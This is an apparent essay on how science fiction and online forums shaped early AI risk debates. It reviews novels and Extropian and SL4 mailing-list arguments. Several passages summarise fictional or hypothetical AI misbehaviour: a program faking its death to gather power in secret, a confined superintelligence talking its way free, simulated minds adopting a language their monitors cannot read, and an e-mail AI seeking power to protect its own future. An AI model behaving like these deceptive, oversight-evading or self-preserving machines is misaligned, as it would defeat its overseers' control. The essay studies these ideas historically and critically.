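# How science fiction writers and online communities shaped early AI risk debates

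## The early AI risk debate and how influence on it can be traced

The early AI risk debate, which ran from about 2000 to 2017, was over whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Novelists, bloggers and members of mailing lists and internet forums did most of the arguing. Because many of them read or wrote science fiction, critics have often traced their fears to novels and films.

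That suspicion has returned. In an October column, *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Ed Finn (2026) calls AI a science fictional idea from the start. Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, points out that companies train language models on text that includes stories about AI, so the stories affect how the models behave. Hardly anyone considered this mechanism in 2000. In the earlier debate, stories could have influence only through their human readers, and that influence is harder to trace.

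### Ideas inherited by 2000

The idea that machines might displace people is older than the computer. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the young English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Applying Darwin's theory to machinery, Butler argued that machines descend from earlier machines, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection, and that each generation regulates itself a little more, until humans become the inferior race. He expected machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, rather than exterminate them, because machines could not reproduce or repair themselves without human hands. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler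 suggests the Darwinian rise* traces the letter into Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), where it became a chapter called "Book of the Machines".

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) introduced the word "robot", and by its end the robots have killed every human except one. In John W. Campbell's story "The Machine" (1935), the people of a distant planet build a thinking machine and have it work out how to make a better one. It improves itself slowly at first, then faster and faster. The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories of the 1940s have three built-in laws. In order of priority, they must not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect themselves. Many of the plots in *I, Robot* (1950) are about how these sensible rules go wrong.

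Campbell's idea became a scientific argument thirty years later. The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion".

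Good's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, though later readers have mostly taken his argument as a warning. He also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, quotes this passage but stops just before the condition.

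*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) was the text that most directly prepared the debate. A biographical note to a reprint of the essay, *What is the Singularity?*, describes Vernor Vinge as a computer scientist, a professor at San Diego State University and a novelist who had won several Hugo Awards, a leading science fiction prize. Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge used the term "technological singularity" for the point at which this happens and existing models of the future stop working.

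Vinge did not think anyone could prevent it. He argued that automation brings such large military and economic advantages that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He also thought confinement would fail, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers could, over years of its own time, come up with helpful advice that would also set it free. He objected to rules like Asimov's on commercial grounds, since rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and competition would favour the unrestricted model.

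Nine of the thirty sources listed in Vinge's essay are stories or novels, two of them by Vinge. The essay cites Greg Bear's "Blood Music", a 1983 magazine story, for the possibility that the great changes might take only hours. AI researchers drew on fiction too. In a 1984 afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, warned that a slight accident of design could lead a powerful machine to put its own goals ahead of ours. Minsky's examples were Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, Arthur C. Clarke's HAL and one of Vinge's characters.

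### Terms

A threat model is a specific account of how AI would cause a catastrophe, covering which system does the damage, by what steps, and why people fail to stop it. In Butler's threat model, people slowly become dependent on machines, while in Čapek's, manufactured workers revolt.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part of that definition is contested. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) objects that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version also counts a failure to reach technological maturity. Bostrom's version therefore puts a nuclear holocaust in the same category as a future in which people live sustainably and fairly without much new technology.

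Superintelligence means a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. One proposed route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, then uses the gain to improve the design again. Hall (2007) recounts in *Self-improving AI* that self-improvement was among the topics proposed for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI research, and that fifty years of attempts to build a system that improves itself indefinitely had failed. Sceptics called the hope of building one the "bootstrap fallacy".

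A fast takeoff, which participants in the debate also called a "hard takeoff" or "foom", is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days to months. Self-improvement makes a fast takeoff conceivable but not certain, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Someone can therefore expect superintelligence and still expect decades of warning.

### Venues and turning points

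- 1991: The Extropians mailing list opens. Its members were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments on Vinge's essay, and the discussion finished on this list.
- April 2000: *Wired* magazine publishes Bill Joy's "Why the future doesn't need us".
- July 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young Extropian without a university education, forms the Singularity Institute. Its main subject became "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for people. In the same year Yudkowsky founds SL4, a mailing list for discussing superintelligence.
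- November 2006: The blog Overcoming Bias begins, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers.
- 2009: LessWrong, a group blog seeded with Yudkowsky's posts, opens to outside contributors. The readers of the two blogs come to call themselves the rationalist community.
- 2014: Oxford University Press publishes Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Brundage (2015), in a review, judged clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature.
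- January 2017: AI researchers, executives and philosophers meet at Asilomar in California and agree on a set of principles for AI.

Joy's essay differs from the rest of this list because its author came from the computer industry and its readers were the general public. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), co-founder and chief scientist of the large computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology share a danger that bombs lack, because their products can copy themselves. He also wrote that machines powerful enough for human-level intelligence might exist by about 2030.

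Joy took his two accounts of the danger from robots from other people. One came from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whom the inventor Ray Kurzweil had quoted in a book. In Kaczynski's account, people let machines make more and more decisions until switching them off would amount to suicide, although nobody hands the machines power and they do not seize it. The other came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to outbid humans for matter, energy and space, much as North American mammals displaced the marsupials of South America. Neither account requires an intelligence explosion or a machine that hates anyone.

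Joy's essay quickly drew attention. By July, Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, was writing a reply that mentioned "a lot of buzz", a CNN interview and several forums at the Aspen Institute. In October, *Our Technological Future* (Dixon, 2000) presented Joy's warning to readers of a technology site as a choice between *Star Trek* and *Terminator*.

Joy's account of changing sides is a rare early record of what moved a prominent engineer. He had grown up on Heinlein, Asimov and *Star Trek*, and had always placed sentient robots "in the realm of science fiction". Then, in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, Kurzweil, whose inventions Joy respected, argued that such robots were a near-term possibility. Joy asks why the robotic disasters that are a staple of the genre had not worried him before. By his account, it took a trusted engineer's argument to alarm him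 after decades of fiction had not. A plague novel by Frank Herbert and the Borg of *Star Trek* then came back to mind as illustrations. This is one man's recollection, written for a magazine. His years of reading may also have made Kurzweil's claim easier to picture than he noticed, though the essay gives no way to check this.

### What "shaped" can mean

Claims that science fiction influenced AI are common and usually vague. Grba describes ideas flowing both ways between the two and says the genre has influenced scientists and engineers so strongly that some colleges use it to introduce students to AI. Such courses are decent evidence that the stories attract students, but not much evidence that a novel ever changed anyone's view of how AI would go wrong.

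A story or a forum may influence a debate by originating an idea, spreading it, recruiting people to it, or raising or lowering its credibility. Each can happen without the others, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Origination is the hardest kind of influence to establish. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Singularity Institute, compiled a timeline of early arguments about AI risk that includes both novels and scientific papers. One entry is Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), about a program that spreads through computer networks, learns to improve itself, fakes its own death and gathers strength in secret. Muehlhauser places the novel under "the treacherous turn", Bostrom's later term for an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. The likeness is close, but Muehlhauser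 offers no evidence that Bostrom or anyone else in the debate got the idea from Ryan.

In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, Skinner (1969), a historian of political thought, complained that scholars claim "influence" when an argument in a later book reminds them of an earlier one. One of his examples is the supposed influence of Hobbes on Locke, which fails when tested. He also objected to the hunt for "anticipations", in which a writer gets credit for a doctrine that nobody had yet formulated. Finding the treacherous turn in a 1977 novel is an example of that hunt. A machine that plays dead and returns makes a good plot whether or not it makes a good forecast, and two people can reach the same idea separately or take it from shared sources, such as Faust and the Sorcerer's Apprentice, which Minsky's afterword also drew on.

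Hindsight makes it hard to interpret even scientists whose words survive. Vinge takes John von Neumann's reported remark about an approaching "singularity" to be about ordinary technical progress. Muehlhauser quotes 1949 lectures to show that von Neumann came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion, while Grba reports that von Neumann had considered runaway AI in the mid-1940s and rejected it. Selection is also a problem. One reader complained that Muehlhauser's timeline, which ends in 1993, left out the many qualified people who doubted the whole idea. Muehlhauser responded by asking for criticisms published before that year.

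To show that an idea came from a story, a researcher needs an early dated text and proof that the later author knew it, such as a citation, a letter, a draft, or a forum post that introduces the idea and refers to the story. Vinge's reference to "Blood Music" proves that he knew the story, but he argued for rapid change mainly by analogy with evolution and cited the story to illustrate it. Private archives also limit what researchers can trace. Subscribers to the Extropians list had agreed to keep its early discussions among themselves, so an idea that seems to begin in a public post from 1999 may be several years older.

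The Finnish historian Markku Hyrkkänen is even more pessimistic. In *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, he considers intellectual influence practically impossible to prove, and thinks that even a proven influence would not explain why a given person took up the idea. The second point applies to Joy and Yudkowsky, who both read science fiction when young, though only Yudkowsky found his vocation through it.

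The spread of ideas is much easier to document, through reprints, links, citations, sales and audiences. Vinge allowed free copying of the 1993 essay, the *Whole Earth Review* ran a slightly changed version, and a robotics server at Carnegie Mellon University hosts a copy titled *Technological Singularity*. A work can also spread ideas without originating any. When a reader suggested adding *The Terminator* to the timeline, Muehlhauser asked what new idea the film had contributed. The reader could name none, and replied that the film was important because it brought old ideas to a wider public. Sales and audience figures measure exposure to ideas, but not whether people believed them.

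The natural evidence for recruitment is testimony. Yudkowsky has written that he became committed to the singularity when he read a single page of Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, and that he knew at once it would be his life's work. On that page Vinge comments on a difficulty he met in writing a story, so Yudkowsky was responding to a novelist's argument and hardly to the plot. Such testimony is biased, because people who read the same page and were unmoved had no reason to record it. Surveys that also reach former members and non-members can correct for some of that bias.

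Association with fiction could raise or lower an argument's credibility with outsiders. Dixon's headline gave Joy's readers a ready image, but that image also gave sceptics a reason to stop reading. In a statement of its aims, the Singularity Institute professed an interest in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling", dismissed robot rebellion as science fiction, and said the danger lay in competition for the scarce resources that people need to live. This disclaimer is good evidence that the institute expected fiction to damage its credibility. Measuring any damage would require giving comparable readers the same argument with and without the robot imagery.

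## What novels and stories said about dangerous AI

Anyone who joined the AI risk debate after 2000 could draw on recent fiction about machines far more capable than people. These books are better evidence of which threat models were available than of what their readers believed, because a novelist has to decide things that an essayist can leave vague: what the machine is, how it gains power, what it wants and what, if anything, stops it. Vernor Vinge, Roger Williams, Charles Stross, Iain M. Banks, Greg Egan and Ted Chiang made these decisions very differently.

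### Runaway machines

In Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), hackers meet in an early form of cyberspace, and one of them, the Mailman, is trying to take over the world. The Mailman turns out to be a security program that grew unnoticed for years after an American intelligence agency abandoned it without deleting every copy. Two of the hackers beat it by seizing so much of the world's computing power that they can match it. *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, a tribute on the blog Noahpinion, picks out ideas that later became standard in the genre. Vinge's AIs improve themselves relentlessly, always want more computing power, and can hijack any system they can communicate with unless another AI prevents it. The tribute adds that a security expert of the 2000s would have found the hijacking almost comically ignorant, though it looks less so now.

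Vinge worked on a far larger scale in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). Scientists unknowingly wake the Blight, an AI that has slept for five billion years and wants little except to spread. It destroys or absorbs millions of civilisations while the characters race to find the "Countermeasure", the one thing that can destroy it. The SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry notes that humans are a very minor species in this galaxy. Noahpinion reads the Blight as authoritarianism in its purest form, an example of how a machine in a novel may stand for something else.

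The most detailed account of good intentions going wrong is Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. According to a Fandom wiki on transhumanism, Williams began it in 1982, could not think of an ending, and returned to it in 1994. It appeared online in 2002, and Williams recalls still receiving hundreds of e-mails about it months later.

Lawrence, a university computer scientist, builds a series of talking machines that obey Asimov's three laws. A chip company gives him a newly discovered method of faster-than-light signalling and enough processors to build a far larger machine, Prime Intellect. Military men want it without the laws, but Lawrence has embedded them so deeply in its memory that removing them would probably leave it unable to speak or reason. The company then threatens to dismantle Prime Intellect unless it soon produces something useful. Prime Intellect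 studies the company's test data, works out a new physics in under a minute and finds that it can move matter at will.

Lawrence has a few minutes to add rules. He forbids the machine to alter people without their permission or to read their minds. He also tries to forbid it to manipulate anyone's surroundings without permission, but the machine rejects this rule because it conflicts with its duty to prevent harm. A hospital is less than two kilometres away, and the machine has already begun to act. Lawrence could still trip the circuit breakers in the basement, but he cannot bring himself to do it because he loves what he has made.

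Almost six hundred years later, nobody can die, and Prime Intellect grants nearly every wish. It has also shut down four hundred inhabited alien worlds, because aliens might one day threaten people and Lawrence's definition of "human" left them out. Williams describes the machine's decisions with a ratio, which divides the impact of taking an action under a given law by the impact of not taking it. The machine has to act when the ratio falls below one. The ratio for undoing the new order is 4.6.

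A woman named Caroline lowers the ratio by arguing with the machine. She tells it that people with nothing left to struggle for are no longer human. She adds that some have had their brains stimulated into permanent pleasure and that, given eternity, everyone will end up that way, so the machine's help will destroy more people than it saved. The ratio falls to 1.12, and to 1.002 when Lawrence says he agrees with her. He then asks the machine to stimulate his own pleasure centre. The ratio reaches 0.999, and the contradiction brings the whole system down.

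Prime Intellect follows its instructions and is never hostile. The trouble comes from what "human" and "harm" mean once circumstances change. Lawrence's safeguard against misuse by soldiers also makes his own mistakes much harder to correct. The speed of the takeover, however, is a premise. Williams explains in a technical note that he had to assume a universe that permits such powers in order to tell the story, so a reader could learn something from the novel about badly specified rules but nothing about how fast a real AI would improve.

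### Writing past the singularity

Vinge encountered the singularity as a practical problem in writing fiction long before his 1993 essay. In 1962, while still at school, he wrote "Bookworm, Run!", a story about enhancing a mind with a computer. The Hugo Book Club Blog quotes his later comment that he had extrapolated technology straightforwardly and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He added that writers face this problem whenever they consider intelligences greater than their own. This is almost certainly the comment that Yudkowsky credited with giving him his life's work.

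In a 2012 lecture at Singularity University, a Californian organisation that Ray Kurzweil co-founded, Vinge said that many readers thought a singularity very likely and objected to supposedly realistic futures without one. But stories set after a singularity were hard to write, he said, because the most important characters would be superhumanly intelligent and ordinary people could not understand much of what they did.

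Vinge got round this by inventing settings that prevent or limit a singularity. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* the laws of physics divide the galaxy into zones. Intelligence cannot exist at the core. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, which allows only limited AI. Superhuman machines can exist further out, and godlike ones at the edge. The prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), takes place wholly in the Slow Zone, where people still travel and fight with recognisable technology. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), he used time instead of space. His characters emerge from stasis fields, where no time passes, onto an Earth that the rest of humanity has left behind.

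These solutions worked well for plots, but they removed much of what an argument about risk would need. In a story where physics limits machine intelligence, no government or company needs to limit it. If the change happens while the characters are in stasis, readers never see the years when people might have steered it. Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006) is set closer to those years, in near-future San Diego. It includes a character called Rabbit who may be an AI, but the main threat is a human scheme for mass mind control.

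### Markets and caretakers

*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) follows several generations of one family through the singularity. In the second chapter of its first part, "Slow Takeoff", firms increasingly run themselves, and Manfred, an entrepreneur of ideas, wants to "set the companies free". He reflects that immortal corporations do not understand death, which is a drawback in dealing with "the humans they graze on".

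In Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, the danger comes from competition among automated businesses rather than from a single machine that rebels. The businesses compete until people can no longer keep up, and their descendants take the solar system apart for computing material. Kirkus Reviews describes this material, computronium, as microscopic AIs that turn all spare matter around a star into copies of themselves. Nothing stops the process, and by the end the family at the center of the book is trying to escape the solar system while it still can. Stross has said that horrible things go on behind the book's cheerful surface, including the death of most of humanity. He also points out that the family's robot cat is really a superintelligence that finds people easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a pet.

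This threat model resembles Moravec's, in which robot industries outbid people. It doesn't require malice or a programming mistake, and a kill switch would be useless because the danger comes from competition between firms.

In Banks's Culture novels, which began to appear in 1987, superintelligent AIs called Minds already run a rich civilisation in which people live at leisure. The Minds mostly want their humans to enjoy themselves, and the humans see no reason to stop them. Samuel Butler had predicted that machines would domesticate humans, and Banks described that kind of life from the inside and made it attractive.

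When Banks's utopia uses violence, it is mostly against other societies, through a department called Special Circumstances. Boucher and McAvan (2026) argue in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* that the novels use this department to excuse authoritarian methods as exceptions, and so offer a justification for such methods in the present. They note that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman have all said they like the books. Liking the books is weak evidence of being influenced by them, and a left-wing utopia is an odd source for libertarian politics. But the novels did give readers a detailed picture of superintelligence as a safe caretaker, which is the opposite of what critics usually say science fiction taught people.

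### Careless makers

In *Crystal Nights*, the Australian novelist Egan (2008) makes the people who build AI the source of danger. Daniel Cliff, a billionaire, owns a processor far faster than any other and plans to use it to evolve conscious minds in a simulated world by wiping out the creatures that disappoint him. Julie Dehghani, the researcher he most wants to hire, refuses because of the suffering this would cause. He tells her that if he doesn't do it, somebody worse will. She asks how his project would stop a rival from running another. He replies that it is a race, that whoever succeeds first will be unstoppable, and that he will not be anyone's slave.

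Cliff goes ahead, but gradually loses control. The creatures, called Phites, learn to talk. He makes them immortal but sterile, and uses software called the Thought Police to suppress ideas he dislikes. Then the Phites start to improve their own brains and adopt a language that the software cannot translate. Cliff freezes their world, and his linguists study the language for six months without making progress. He restarts the world anyway because competitors are catching up. He now depends on Phites who still speak the old language to explain what the others are doing, and on one informant, Primo.

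Finally, Cliff gives the Phites a laboratory in the physical world and forbids his staff to slow the simulation down while they use it. The Phites want children but have no room for them. Within a day they overtake human physics, create a small universe of their own and escape into it, taking the hardware with them. Cliff is burned over sixty per cent of his body but survives, and he doesn't regret what he did. One reviewer in *BSFA nominee*, Vector's round-up of opinions on the story, had expected the fate of Frankenstein and cheered when the creatures found "a third way".

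The threat in this story is unusually close to institutional failure. Cliff knows he can no longer understand his system, but he runs it because he fears losing a race. Yet the Phites do not conquer anyone, and they suffer far more than he does. His deputy resigns, mocking the idea of a war in which "überdorks" turn the moon into a computer. He guesses that the Phites were only forty or fifty years ahead of human science.

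That guess fits Egan's argument elsewhere that people have already crossed the threshold of abstract reasoning, so with enough time they could understand anything another mind could. The plot also contains an objection. The Phites think millions of times faster than Cliff's team and gain their lead in an afternoon and evening. If they had wanted to fight, a fifty-year lead in physics would have been enough, whether or not people could eventually have learned the same physics.

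Egan's novel *Zendegi* (2010) has no superintelligence. In Egan's synopsis, a scientist named Nasim returns from America to Iran and uses maps of the human brain to make lifelike characters for a virtual world. Martin, a journalist, wants her to make a partial copy of him that could help raise his son if he dies. The moral danger is that a company might create something that has part of a person's mind but no clear rights.

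Egan contrasted this modest project with a grand one, the "Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project", which Nasim calls "Bullshit Squared". Its backers expect an intelligence explosion to produce a godlike being within weeks or perhaps hours. Churchland, an ageing billionaire, considers funding it in the hope of living for ever, and warns that Al Qaeda might otherwise build a despotic superintelligence. Fifteen years later a spokesman still promises success within five years. He says each new "Godlet" will by definition surpass the last in both intelligence and benignity. *Greg Egan's 2010 novel, Zendegi, has a few scenes satirizing rationalists*, a post on a forum hostile to the rationalist community, quotes these scenes enthusiastically and at length.

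Another character, Nate Caplan, introduces himself by his IQ and runs a blog called Overpowering Falsehood. The Bootstrap Project ends by turning five billion dollars into "padded salaries and empty verbiage". A LessWrong post, *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, passed on a review that identified the blog as Overcoming Bias and linked the project to Yudkowsky's ideas. The reviewer found the satire feeble, and also ironic because Yudkowsky had called Egan's *Permutation City* the best science fiction book ever written and had said that a line in *Diaspora* changed how he thought about the singularity.

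Egan's mockery of the promised timetable and the begging for money was fair, because the movement asked for donations on the strength of an untested forecast. The joke about benignity was less fair. Yudkowsky argued for Friendly AI because he believed that a more intelligent machine would not automatically be kinder, and that somebody therefore had to work out how to make it so. Nasim also finds it hard to reason with Caplan because "tenth-rate science fiction" has formed his view of the world, so an admired science fiction writer was making the same accusation as the movement's critics. A later Egan story, "Death and the Gorgon", mocks a similar movement, and *Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"*, by a member of the subculture, agreed that it deserved satire.

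Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* also appeared in 2010. A company sells "digients", virtual pets with simple minds that learn from their owners. Ana, a former zookeeper, and Derek, an animator, spend years teaching them. Then the digients go out of fashion, the company collapses, and the virtual world they live in becomes obsolete. Moving them to a new one costs more than their remaining owners can pay, and a buyer offers money for copies to use for sex. The digients never gain power over anyone. They want company and some say in their own lives, but they are limited by outdated software and lack of money.

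Chiang argues against a fast takeoff on the grounds that a machine acquires common sense no faster than a child does, so twenty years' worth takes twenty years. The Strange Horizons reviewer, who covered the novella together with *Zendegi*, was not convinced. He or she saw no reason why a digient should mispronounce "triangle" like a toddler when its makers could give it a dictionary and a reliable memory, and thought the book worked better as a fantasy. The objection has proved partly right, since today's language models learned to write from huge collections of text without anyone raising them. The reviewer also noted that hardly anyone in either book still believes in an AI like HAL.

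### What the conventions favour

Novelists usually want an opponent with intentions, because readers follow a struggle between characters more easily than the workings of a system. The Mailman and the Blight are both opponents of this kind. This habit favours the threat model of one agent with one goal, and makes it hard to write about thousands of ordinary programs that together do harm nobody intended. Stross came nearest to writing about that, but even he used a character, a cat, to represent the machine economy.

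Fast AI failures are easier to make exciting than slow ones because they give the story a deadline, though slow failures may be no less likely. The decisive events in *Prime Intellect* take minutes, which leaves no place for regulators, insurers, lawsuits or the series of smaller accidents from which an industry might learn. Chiang's story covers about a decade and has room for bankruptcies and software upgrades, but a reviewer in *Strange Horizons* complained that without a strong plot the writing could fall flat.

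When a story has only a few makers, the fate of the world depends on their character. Lawrence fails because he loves his creation, and Cliff because he is vain and in a hurry. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), an article in the journal SFRA Review, objects to the popular idea that machine learning systems "teach themselves". People make decisions at every stage of building these systems, and in marketing, regulating and governing them. A plot with one genius and one machine leaves out most of these people, and so also leaves out disasters that happen when every department roughly follows its rules.

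These stories pay little attention to people misusing AI, because a human villain soon becomes a minor figure in a story with a superhuman machine. In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, military men want a machine that will kill, but they drop out of the action once Prime Intellect has power of its own.

Authors also need a conflict that people can follow and preferably influence. This need is a reason to doubt that fiction makes AI more frightening than it should be. Hackers defeat the Mailman, and Caroline talks a near-omnipotent machine into a breakdown. If a superintelligence were as far beyond people as Vinge believed, nobody could count on an ending like these. A reader who took these conventions literally would overestimate the chance of a last-minute rescue.

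Stories about literal-minded wish-granters, such as "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," are much older than the computer. When the wish-granter is a machine, such stories draw attention to badly worded goals. They also assume that the machine does exactly what its instructions say, so the writer can trace the whole disaster to the wording. By contrast, Cliff tries to breed gratitude and loyalty into the Phites' culture, and they turn out to want something else.

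The critics' suspicion is therefore partly reasonable, because several conventions of the genre make a single runaway agent easier to imagine than the alternatives. The stronger claim, that the genre set the terms of the debate, does not fit the dates well. *True Names*, *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *Prime Intellect*, the works discussed here that centre on one runaway machine, were all complete or well under way by 1994. Between 2005 and 2010, readers of new science fiction had plenty of other threat models to choose from: Stross wrote about runaway competition, Vinge about misuse, Egan about a reckless race and Chiang about neglect.

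Six authors are not a fair sample, and other fiction continued the old pattern. The alternatives also appeared after Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, so the older books could still have shaped its first ideas. But Good had already described the single self-improving machine in 1965, in an argument rather than a story. By 2010 fiction was clearly borrowing from the forums too, since Egan took the Bootstrap Project from them. If forum members kept discussing one runaway agent while novelists they admired wrote about other dangers, the members' own arguments and habits must be part of the explanation. On LessWrong, these included a rule against treating fiction as evidence.

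### Fiction compared with AI as it was built

In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (November 2026), the writer James Yu tried to find out which stories had come closest to real AI. He grouped features of the technology by how people created it, what it could do and how they used it. He then scored each work from 0 to 5 on every feature and combined the scores into a total. Chiang's novella came first with 65, ahead of a 2020 story by Ken Liu (62), Kim Stanley Robinson's *Aurora* (61), Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (61) and William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (60).

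Chiang scored highest for deployment, with full marks for the economics of selling and maintaining AI, but got 1 out of 5 for scaling, the discovery that larger models trained on more data become more capable. Heinlein did well for a 1966 scene in which a computer learns what is funny from jokes that people have graded, which Yu compares to learning from human feedback. None of the five earned any points for AI that makes research discoveries. Yu also found no work from before 2017 that foresaw popular chatbots leading within a few years to agents that produce new mathematics.

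The scoring method is Yu's own, including the choice of features, the marks and their weights. His published figures fit weights of roughly 40, 35 and 25 per cent for creation, capabilities and deployment. With equal weights, Chiang would still lead these five, but Liu would fall from second place to joint last. Yu agrees with Ursula Le Guin that science fiction describes rather than predicts. Reactor's *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future* (2026) goes further and calls it ridiculous to judge the genre by its forecasts, given their abysmal record.

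Yu's features also cover how AI works and how people use it, but stories get no separate score for how AI might cause a catastrophe. A story can therefore score well whatever threat it depicts, or if it depicts none. Chiang's story about harmless digients ranked first, while *Avogadro Corp* (2011), which ranked fifth, is about an e-mail program that learns from a vast record of messages which words get results, then starts gathering computing power and influence to protect its own future.

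## Mailing lists, 1998 to 2005

Mailing list messages are dated, and their writers usually quote whoever they are answering, so a historian can check who raised an idea first and who disagreed. This is rarely possible with novels. The two most useful archives for the early AI risk debate are those of the Extropians list and SL4.

Enthusiasm for technology, not fear of AI, brought the Extropians together. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, described them as computer geeks and technology enthusiasts who wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments. Anyone on their mailing list who wanted to slow AI down would have been unusual.

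### The 1998 debate on Vinge's singularity

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered each one. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join an open debate on the Extropians list.

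Hanson had invited I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian, but none of them commented. Three of the thirteen people who commented were science fiction writers: Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick. Several others, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, already belonged to the list. The debate is good evidence of what interested people thought, but not of scientific opinion at the time.

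Benford, a physicist and novelist, predicted that most of humanity would take no part in a singularity. He argued that any runaway process meets resistance because nothing works perfectly, and that a small group that raced ahead would still suffer glitches and power failures. It would also have to protect its physical needs against everyone it had left behind. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite, but thought that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on people.

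Brin was more interested in motives. He placed the singularity in a long line of hopes for salvation through knowledge, which included Marxism, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. He noted that such hopes often go with contempt for ordinary society, which is often unkind to nerds. Yet he thought a singularity very likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", which is the kind of reasoning he had warned about. Vinge applied the warning to himself, and suspected that he had come to the subject hoping logic and technology would satisfy some inner need. He also pointed out that a singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity.

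Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, disputed the timetable. He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he questioned why it would be better at raising its own intelligence than human cognitive scientists, who had not managed to raise theirs. He argued that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He thought that enormous gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge still expected a very fast transition, though he considered a slow one much safer and hoped for it.

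More's comment provoked Yudkowsky, who was about nineteen and thought More underestimated how different an AI would be from a person. He began drafting "Coding a Transhuman AI", his first design for a "seed AI", a program that improves itself and may start far below human level. By 2000 the draft had grown into his first long treatment of the subject and also covered how to make such an AI friendly.

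Hanson wrote on the list that an essay by Yudkowsky came closest, of anything he had seen, to a coherent argument for explosive growth. In the essay's example, computers double in speed every two years, and computers as capable as people take over designing them. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the speed is infinite. Hanson objected that doubling times had not shortened in proportion to the number of people designing computers, and that nobody would expect them to halve if that number doubled. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the example only to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider it a plausible forecast.

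His real reason for confidence was that he thought he himself could build a transhuman AI within five years, given as much computing power as a human brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project". He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later, though nobody on the list could test these claims.

Vinge then ranked his own scenarios, putting a very hard takeoff across finely distributed computer networks first and a future with no singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software, second. Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes would come with superhumans.

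Members of the list used stories as shared examples. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, told Hanson that Vinge's idea was too abstract to debate, but that people could debate the model of the singularity in *True Names*, "Blood Music", *A Fire Upon the Deep* or any of four other works. A novelist had already filled in the assumptions, so critics had something definite to attack. But he thought the question depended on how a specific AI would behave, since nobody can win a battle of analogies. Damien Sullivan argued against Vinge using Vinge's own zones and the shape-changers of *Star Trek*. Sullivan wrote that companies already organise people into something superhuman, so in a sense the singularity has happened.

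Others argued without drawing on fiction. In *Singularity*, Finney (1998) questioned the claim that people could no more understand posthumans than insects understand people. He gave the example of a butterfly, which knows nothing of human thought but predicts human behavior well enough to survive by avoiding large animals.

The participants spent far more time discussing how fast change would come, and whether anyone could predict what would follow, than whether people would survive. An exception was Vinge's scenario of two states racing to build the first superintelligence, each spying on the other and taking bigger risks as the race neared its end. He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

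### Yudkowsky's change of mind

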